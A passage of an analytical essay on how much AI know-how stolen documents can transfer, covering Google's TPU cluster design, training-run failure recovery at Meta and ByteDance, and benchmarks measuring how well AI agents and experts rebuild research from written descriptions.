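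| Manufacture | Requirements for size, power and packaging | A chip plant, memory suppliers, test equipment | Manufacturing generation and typical power use |
| Boards, power and cooling | Layouts and power budgets | Enough electricity, cooling plant, technicians | Photographs and rack layouts |
| Network | Wiring plan and protocols | Switches, optical parts, settings that suit the actual cables | The full wiring scheme of one TPU system |
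| Compilers and communication software | How the programs divide the work | Source code, compatible versions of other software, tuning on real jobs | Many open-source programs |
| Scheduling | Rules for placing and moving jobs | The scheduler itself and an exact inventory of the machines | The life of a job, step by step |
| Keeping a training run alive | Recovery procedures and alarm thresholds | Spare machines, live measurements, people on call | Failure rates, recovery methods, some thresholds |

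Verification means testing a chip design in simulation before anyone manufactures it, because a mistake in the finished chip can cause months of delay. Companies build up large collections of test programs, many of them written after something went wrong. A thief could easily copy these programs, but the charges against Ding don't mention any. A recipient working from the TPU specifications alone would have to find out for itself which parts of the design are easy to get wrong.

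Google designs its TPUs with outside partners, and MediaTek has joined Broadcom as one of them for the eighth generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. A thief inside Google can't copy what only those partners know, and the chip manufacturer has its own know-how. A receiver that buys finished GPUs can skip both chip design and manufacturing.

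Power and cooling depend heavily on the site. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of language models, records that training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the GPUs ran differently in the midday heat. An engineer couldn't predict the exact pattern from another site's documents, but could measure it in a few days.

Software causes a different kind of trouble because it has to work with other software that keeps changing. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the problems a team had when it trained Solar Open, a language model, on 60 servers with Nvidia's then-new B200 chips. A compiler did not yet support the latest version of Nvidia's software. Throughput fell by 22 percent when the team went from 16 servers to 60, and a conflict over access to the data made start-up take more than eight hours. Nobody could have put these problems in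 a design document before the machines arrived, but the team described them in its own technical report, so the next team can read about them.

### What Google has published about its TPU clusters

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian et al., 2023) describes a Google machine with 4,096 chips in enough detail to draw its wiring. Each rack holds a cube of 64 chips, four along each edge. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, so a cube has 96 links and the 64 cubes together have 6,144. The links run to optical switches, which use movable mirrors to connect any cube to any other. Each switch has 128 working ports, so the machine needs 48 switches.

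They also explain why Google went to this trouble. Four chips share one host computer, so the whole machine has 1,024 hosts, and in a fixed network a job that uses all of them can run only when every host works. If hosts fail independently and each is available a fraction p of the time, the chance that all of them are working is

p^1024

This is 36 percent if p is 99.9 percent, but only about 1 in 30,000 if p is 99 percent. Movable mirrors let the operators leave out a rack with a broken host and connect a spare rack instead.

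Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Resiliency at Scale*, describe the software that runs these machines. A job goes through the following steps:

1. A user asks for a block of chips of a certain shape.
2. Borg, Google's scheduler, picks free racks.
3. A program called the Pod Manager turns the mirrors to connect them.
4. Each machine runs a short sample job, and a checker compares its hardware readings with a set of thresholds.
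5. Another program works out the routes for data between chips, and training starts.
6. A monitor on every host watches for faults. If it finds a serious one, Borg moves the job to healthy racks, where it resumes from the last saved copy.

Zu and colleagues even give failure rates. On an average day, 0.08 percent of the host machines fail, or slightly less than one machine in a full system. An engineer planning a rival cluster could lawfully take the whole architecture, and the reasons for it, from these two papers. But Zu and colleagues don't give the values of the thresholds in the fourth step, describe the internal design of the network switches on the chips, or publish the programs.

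The seven categories of stolen secrets would fill some of these gaps. The first category covers the TPU's four main components. The papers already describe several of these, down to the size of the units that multiply matrices. *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023) also gives the chip's speed and typical power use. The stolen documents also covered instruction sets and what the U.S. Department of Justice calls "implementation level details".

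Google's two papers hardly discuss its GPU systems or its network card, so the stolen documents on those subjects would add more. But a receiver can read detailed papers on GPU clusters from Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and can buy a network card from another supplier.

Papers describing the TPUs appeared well after the technology was in use. The TPU v4 had been in use since 2020 when Jouppi and colleagues described it. They also described one of its components, a processor for recommendation systems, which had been part of every TPU since the second version. Ding started copying in May 2022, so his documents on the TPU v4 would have put a recipient one to two years ahead of someone who waited for the papers. They would also have contained details that the papers omit. His documents on version 6 would probably have given a longer lead.

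The Google patents that Ding's lawyers pointed to should also be quite useful to a capable receiver, because US law requires a patent to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. But companies patent many ideas they never use, and a patent needn't identify the version or settings used in production.

### What an interruption costs

In most large training runs, the chips work in lockstep, so the failure of a single chip usually stops the whole job. Operators must notice the failure, find and replace the faulty machine, restart the job and repeat the work done since the last saved copy. The time this takes is a good measure of skill because companies report it and it directly affects cost.

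In 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. If each costs r hours, the share of the period lost is

419 × r / (54 × 24)

The table applies this formula to three values of r. The last column assumes that interruptions keep arriving at the same rate however long the run takes.

| Time lost per interruption | Share of the period lost | Days needed for 50 days of useful training |
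|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5.4% | 53 |
| 30 minutes | 16.2% | 60 |
| 90 minutes | 48.5% | 97 |

Two companies with identical chips could therefore take 53 and 97 days to train the same model. Meta's cluster did useful work more than 90 percent of the time. Even if interruptions caused all the lost time, they took up less than 17 minutes each on average, counting another 47 that were planned.

Ninety minutes is a pessimistic average, but a single interruption can easily last that long. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that most failures produce an error message within about a minute, and that finding the faulty machine then takes 2 to 15 minutes. But a job can hang without an error message, and with standard settings the communication software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before it reports a problem. ByteDance's engineers once spent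 more than an hour and a half manually diagnosing a hang, and more than eight hours finding a GPU that occasionally made calculation errors.

Slow networks are also expensive. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to research that *MCCL* (2026) cites.

The problem gets worse with size. *MCCL* also repeats an estimate that if each network link in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails once in five years, the first failure will come in less than half an hour (five years divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes). Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta's usual method of restarting the whole job kept a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs doing useful work 95 to 97 percent of the time. At 100,000 GPUs they expect a failure every 18 minutes, and a restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44 percent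 of the time for useful work.

Meta responded by dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the others continue. This cut the loss to about 3 minutes per failure and raised useful time to 80 percent. Even a complete set of recovery documents from a 16,000-GPU cluster would not have included this method, but a receiver can now read about it in Meta's paper.

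### How much of the skill is in recovery code and incident reports

Wan and colleagues describe the program of about 40,000 lines that ByteDance uses to keep its training runs going. It kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work up to 97 percent of the time. Many of its rules encode judgements that an experienced operator might otherwise make. For example, it normally waits for a second network alert within five minutes before removing a machine, because some network faults clear up on their own. When a job hangs, it may remove a whole group of eight machines even though usually only one or two are faulty, because searching for the faulty ones would keep thousands of GPUs idle.

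In 19 large training jobs, a program resolved nearly two-thirds of the failures with three simple responses: removing a machine that had failed a check, trying again without changing anything, or going back to an earlier version of the code. Anyone who stole the program would get these rules, the order in which to try them, and thresholds that had worked at ByteDance. Wan and colleagues have already published many of these details.

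The program deals less well with rare faults. It resolves the most common type of GPU error in about a minute and a half on average, but takes 71 minutes when the model's calculations produce a result that isn't a number. Meta had similar trouble on 32,000 GPUs, where calculation errors caused 37 of 678 interruptions and took engineers several hours to several days to trace. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous. The engineers found the faulty machine by working out which server held those weights.

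A spy could not have copied that skill before the engineers used it. Afterwards, they wrote a program that runs identical training on different servers and looks for results that don't match, and a spy could copy that program. Incident reports can also record findings that are hard to guess. ByteDance's engineers traced one slowdown to a diagnostic tool that had removed a limit on the GPUs' clock speed, which unexpectedly made the GPUs run slower. Reading about this might save another team days of investigation.

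Stolen recovery code and incident reports could transfer most of the skill needed to recover from common failures in 10 minutes rather than 90. A receiver would have to adapt the code to its own machines and, in ByteDance's case, replace an internal scheduler and database. Rare failures would still require people who can investigate problems they haven't seen before. At Meta, such failures accounted for about one interruption in twenty but took a disproportionate amount of the engineers' time.

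The receiver may be able to learn some of this without a huge cluster. Meta's engineers built a simulator that runs parts of a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors. In the simulation, groups of GPUs took nine seconds to agree on which groups were healthy. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and later measured 0.7 seconds on the real machines too. The simulator can't reveal faults in GPU code, however.

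A single copy of the code would also miss improvements that engineers make during a run. At ByteDance, 17 percent of all recorded incidents were restarts that engineers chose to make, usually to change the code or data. Over two long runs, this work made training 1.25 and 1.58 times as fast as at the start, so code stolen on the first day would have run at 80 and 63 percent of the final speed.

### Training logbooks

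Some teams have published records they kept during this work. Meta released its records from training the language model OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. They document more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an openly documented run on 480 GPUs in which hardware failed almost every week. The team classified the failures and explained how it kept four spare servers ready.

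Logbooks like these are good evidence that teams can write down much of their operating experience, including their mistakes, but they rarely publish such records. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models trained in Spain, mentions that earlier projects have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions". Companies may keep much fuller logbooks internally, and those would be more useful to a receiver than most design documents.

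A logbook still records one team's problems on one cluster. The Salamandra team trained on a brand-new cluster, so it had to expect more faulty GPUs and more maintenance. A team receiving stolen records would often have a new cluster too, while the records might come from one whose operators had removed the worst machines long ago. The size of the run also matters. A team that reads about an interruption every eight hours on 992 GPUs learns how to restart a job, but not that restarting the whole job becomes unworkable at 100,000 GPUs.

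### What engineers lose when they change companies

The design of these clusters helps explain the remark, relayed by Ding's recruiter, that Google's engineers may not adapt well elsewhere. Google's recovery process uses Borg and the Pod Manager. Meta uses its own version of Nvidia's communication software and its own private cloud, and ByteDance has its internal scheduler. An engineer who leaves any of these companies loses the tools they learned to find and fix problems with, and the colleagues who knew the neighbouring systems.

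An engineer who leaves keeps the more general lessons, such as having spare machines ready, suspecting the hardware when a calculation goes wrong, and measuring and reducing restart time. Other companies evidently value such people, since the Meta paper lists two of its co-authors at Thinking Machines Labs and Genesis Molecular AI. The paper doesn't describe what they could use in their new jobs, so the division between lessons that carry over and tools that don't is partly an inference. If it is right, stolen internal documents would be most useful to a receiver that had also hired somebody who knew the tools mentioned in them.

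These differences between companies may be shrinking. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that Google has nearly 100 TPU customers and now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres. Customers need instructions to run these machines, so Google presumably has to write down some of what its staff could once learn from each other.

### How fast the documents age

The basic architecture changes slowly. The largest training machine in Google's eighth TPU generation has 9,600 chips, up from 4,096 in the TPU v4, but has the same general network layout, according to Google Cloud. It also still uses optical switches to work around failures. Someone who learned the reasons for that design in 2022 could have applied that knowledge in 2026.

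More detailed documents age faster. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes new host processors for the whole generation, a fourth generation of liquid cooling and a different network layout for the chip that runs finished models. Google introduced four new TPU systems in 2026. The chips' workload has also changed. In 2016, recurrent neural networks, an older design for handling text and speech, made up 29 percent of the work on Google's first TPU, which only ran finished models. By October 2022, they made up 2 percent of the training on the TPU v4, while transformers made up 57 percent. A design document on balancing a chip for the older work could mislead someone building one for language models.

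Incident reports can go out of date within one generation of chips. Faulty GPU calculations used to be the leading cause of interruptions at Meta, but they fell to fourth place after engineers dealt with particular faults and removed bad GPUs. Memory faults became the leading cause, so an engineer relying on Meta's older reports would have looked in the wrong place first. Failures of devices on the servers' internal connections also rose from negligible to 18 percent, partly because of a bug in the storage drives' built-in software.

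Settings and software versions may become outdated within weeks. *TrainMover* (2024) explains that new training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, security patches and driver updates, and such maintenance interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run at least once a day. Some techniques also become less useful as the hardware matures. Wan and colleagues expect to rely less on removing whole groups of machines once better diagnostic tools exist for the newest GPUs.

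A company running the latest chips needs recent documents, but one that export controls have limited to older chips can still use documents from the years when those chips were new. The operators who wrote those documents may have already found and recorded most of the common faults, so an old archive could be more useful to the second company than a new one.

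## Rebuilding AI work from written descriptions: tests on people and AI systems

Since 2025, several groups have run experiments that test the question more directly than any spy case or lawsuit. They give a reader a written account of some AI work, allow no contact with its authors, and measure how much the reader can rebuild. The reader is sometimes a person but usually an AI agent, a language model that can write and run programs by itself for hours. Because the tasks are small, the same reader can attempt one with and without the document, a comparison that no historical case allows.

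### Replicating a paper without its code

OpenAI built one of the first of these tests. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading conference, writing all the code from scratch without seeing the original code. The team then ran each agent's code on a fresh machine, and an AI judge checked it against a list of requirements that the team had written with one of the paper's authors. The lists contain 8,316 requirements in all, covering whether the right code exists, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. The score is the share of requirements met, weighted by importance.

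The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. OpenAI's o1 model reached 24.4 percent in a version that stopped agents from quitting early. o1 scored 43.4 percent when judged only on whether it had written the right code, so much of the difficulty lay in making the code run and produce the published results.

Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning also tried four of the papers. On three of these, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 percent for o1. The model wrote a lot of code in the first hour but hardly improved after that, and the people overtook it after about a day.

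Specialists rebuilt less than half of a paper in 48 hours, which is slight evidence that know-how stays with people when work is known only from a publication. A score of 100 percent is not a realistic standard, because Starace and colleagues found that even the authors' own code is often incomplete or contains bugs. The participants also worked from a publication, which leaves out much that an internal file would include. However, they all received a sheet of the authors' clarifications, much as Collins's laser builders telephoned the people whose article they were following. The result is hardly evidence about stolen code, which the rules excluded.

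*PaperBenchX* (UniPat AI, 2026), a successor to PaperBench, shows how much harder the task gets outside machine learning. It gave agents 93 papers from fields such as antenna design, photonics and chemistry, where they had to operate specialized simulation software. The best of ten agents earned more than 90 percent of the marks on only 13 papers, and no agent did so on 71 of them. All the tasks were possible, since experts had completed them beforehand within the same limits. Average scores ranged from 28 to 59 percent, much better than the number of complete replications suggests. The agents often built and ran a plausible simulation but failed to establish that its result was valid. Antennas and photonics are closer to network hardware than most machine-learning papers are, so for the physical parts of a cluster, *PaperBenchX* supports the people view somewhat more strongly than PaperBench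 does.

Readers also get better at replication with practice. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model on replication tasks. Using coding agents as tools, the model outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it hadn't seen. This slightly favours the receiver view, because the skill carried over from one document to another.

Published code is often not enough to rerun an experiment. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that tried to rerun experiments from 40 papers, and 47 percent of its plans stopped before running any command, most often because the published code came with too little information on how to run it. About a third of the plans that did run ended in errors, including results that didn't match. This counts against the view that files contain most of the know-how that matters, but mainly when a theft is incomplete.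 Researchers often publish code as an afterthought, whereas a company that runs its code every day has scripts to start it, and a thief can copy those too.

### Pseudocode, descriptions and the working program

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on one server with eight GPUs. By May 2025 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, and had published the full program for each record. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these records into tests. An agent received the program for one record and had to match the next. The share of the improvement that it recovered is

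(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it recovered half.

Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20 percent on average. In the other runs, agents received pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-code), a plain-text description, a short paper, or a combination of these. The table shows the range of percentages recovered across five ways of organizing the agent's search.

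| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43 | 7–20 | 13–23 | 5–18 |
| Text description | 16–26 | 6–10 | 9–19 | 3–14 |
| Short paper | 12–25 | 9–20 | 15–24 | 6–34 |
| All three | 24–46 | 24–41 | 14–26 | 10–31 |

Pseudocode helped o3-mini about twice as much as either kind of prose. But even an accurate document can evidently hinder a reader who isn't ready to use it. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

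Zhao and colleagues also ran the volunteers' original programs on their own machines and got almost exactly the same times. The code therefore reproduced nearly all of each improvement without the volunteers' help, while agents given the best set of descriptions recovered less than half. For code, this strongly supports the view that files contain most of what matters, but it is evidence against that view for written descriptions, at least with the agents of early 2025. The conditions were favourable to transfer, since each program is a single file that its author meant to share and runs on standard hardware.

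In another test, the agent had to build each record on its own previous attempt. It recovered about 60 percent of the first improvement, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. When it started from the true program instead, it recovered about 60 percent of the second improvement too. Small errors in a copy add up, so a spy who delivers each new version of the code may be far more useful than one who delivers a single version and then descriptions of the changes.

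Newer agents do much better at the speedrun. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks 18 models on a version of the contest focused on the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had closed about 41 percent of the gap to the target after one day and 81.7 percent after 8.7 days. AI systems have also set records in the main contest. One, described in *Aster* (2026), cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds.

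The contest also provides a rough estimate of what this kind of knowledge costs. METR (2026) estimates that a further one percent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have made training 33 times as fast in 82 documented steps. Anyone who copies the latest program gets all of these improvements. At $2,500 for each percent, they would have cost nearly $900,000, although the early steps were surely cheaper.

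### Design notes without the code

The charges against Ding list design documents and specifications but no source code. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar documents on 26 kernels, the small programs that carry out the core calculations on a GPU. An agent wrote each kernel twice, once by itself and once with notes on the experts' design. The notes explained the algorithm, how the data should move and which low-level tricks to use, but left out the experts' code and settings.

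The scores below measure the speed of the agents' kernels relative to a first working version written by another model. The experts' own kernels score 2.33. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Gain | Share of the gap to the experts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 | 24% | Already ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 67% | 98% |
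| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 | 53% | 69% |
| Kimi-K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 19% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 14% | 14% |

The models in the middle gained most, as in the earlier invented example of a novice, an experienced follower and a near-peer. Claude Opus 4.8 almost caught up with the experts using only the experts' notes. The two weakest models mainly learned to write more kernels that worked at all, and GPT-6 Astra had already beaten the experts without help. Unlike the East German industries, which differed in many ways besides ability, the models all had the same notes, tools and hardware, so this is the cleanest evidence for the receiver view. It makes that view much more plausible for software, even though it covers only five models. The experts' kernels come from well-known systems, many of them public, so the models may have learned some of the designs in training. In that case,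 the test understates what secret notes would add.

Most of GPT-6 Astra's gain came from the high-level description of the algorithm, the kind of secret that Amodei thinks can be a few lines long. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 also gained considerably from the low-level tricks, which would be harder to pass on in casual conversation.

### AI systems in place of engineers

A recipient of stolen documents and code who lacks the original engineers might use AI systems instead. These systems can read thousands of pages of unfamiliar code in an afternoon, suggest a repair and test it. But an experienced engineer also knows which experiment to run next, and that skill is harder to test.

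Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure research judgment separately from programming. In each of eight research tasks, a "Researcher" decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A fixed AI "Coder" wrote the programs, ran them on a single GPU and reported back. The Researcher was either an AI model or one of 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each Researcher had 40 hours of GPU time, and the human experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

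On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, needing about 17 GPU hours to match a result that took the expert 40. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost an average of $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

If a fraction s of a project consists of such experiments, replacing the best experts with the model would reduce the total time to

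(1 − s) + s / 2.3

of what it was. With s at one-third, the project would take 19 percent less time. Most receivers don't employ experts this good, so they might gain more, but real research is also messier than the test. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any smaller improvement, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

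TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem to solve, so it doesn't test the choice of problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing and about 77 percent agreement between people. Agreeing with researchers isn't the same as being right, but the results suggest that models need to improve more at choosing research directions than at pursuing them.

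Udinmwen (2026) reports similarly uneven figures from OpenAI in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but they fail 75 percent of complex programming tasks in the software that runs finished models.

The experts in TasteVal were skilled outsiders who had not built the system in question. The result therefore suggests that AI can replace much of the general skill of a good hire, but not what a Google engineer remembers about Google's cluster. This moderately weakens the people view for research that runs as software, because general skill was part of what a receiver had to hire people for. It also makes stolen weights more valuable, because a thief who takes the weights of a model this capable gets some of a practitioner's skill with them.

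### Faults that the tests leave out

TasteVal used one GPU, and the speedrun uses eight. Scoring a result in TasteVal typically takes less than ten minutes, whereas Meta's engineers sometimes needed days to trace a calculation error on a large cluster. None of these tests includes a machine that makes an arithmetic error once a week, a bad batch of cables, or a supplier who has changed a component without telling anyone.

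An AI agent can help with some of this by reading logs and comparing servers faster than a person can. OpenAI's 79 percent for checks on training runs is encouraging, but the remaining fifth may well include the rare failures that cause the longest delays. An agent also can't learn much about rare faults before the receiver has built the cluster. For running a large cluster, these results should weaken the people view only slightly.

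### What AI agents write down

Using AI agents also puts more of the work into written records that can be stolen. An engineer may ask a colleague in person to try something, but an agent usually gets its instructions as text and leaves a log of what it did. In TasteVal, every experiment left a written description, a record of measurements and a report. The human experts also had to instruct the Coder in writing, so files captured choices they might otherwise have shared only in conversation.

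Agents sometimes also record their reasons. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep generating text while it waited for results. The model often wrote down a numerical prediction for each experiment and the conditions under which it would stop it early. Such expectations let a reader see why a team gave up on an idea, but design documents rarely include them.

Models can already make some use of records like these. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each and the results of earlier ones in the same run. The models have closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the score won't change and the limit set by random variation. Better predictions would let a receiver skip experiments. But every model had the earlier results, so the test doesn't show how much the records contributed.

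This supports the view that files carry most of what matters, and that they will carry more as agents do more of the work. How much more is uncertain, because nobody has measured how much of a company's know-how its agents' logs contain. Some parts of the logs are also more valuable than others. A receiver with an equally good model can reproduce much of the reasoning by asking the same question, but it can get the results only by stealing them or running the computation again.

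### Whether AI makes stolen files more or less valuable

An AI system that helps a receiver understand stolen files may also help the receiver manage without them. The table shows how AI could change the invented figures in the earlier example, where P is the number of months a receiver needs with public sources, F the number with the stolen files, and H the number with some of the original engineers.

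| Effect of AI | P | F | H | Months the files save | Value relative to the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Shortens all three by a third | 24 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Helps most with using the files | 24 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Helps most with rediscovery | 18 | 16 | 12 | 2 | 0.33 |

Claude Opus 4.8's large gain from design notes fits the third row. GPT-6 Astra's smaller gain fits the fourth, as does a recent Berkeley test described in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Researchers deleted the code for the main contribution from 48 published projects and left the rest in place. In five hours and without internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a replacement that beat the original in 28 of them. A thief who had copied everything except the secret part would be in much the same position. The test probably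 makes rediscovery look too easy, since the surrounding code reveals what is missing and the model may have seen the published ideas in training.

For self-contained software, a receiver with the best AI systems is probably moving towards the fourth row, while one with weaker systems can still gain a lot from the files if it is good enough to use them. Records of how hardware behaved should keep their value longer, because a model may be able to rediscover an algorithm but can't work out from public sources that a diagnostic tool had been slowing down ByteDance's GPUs.
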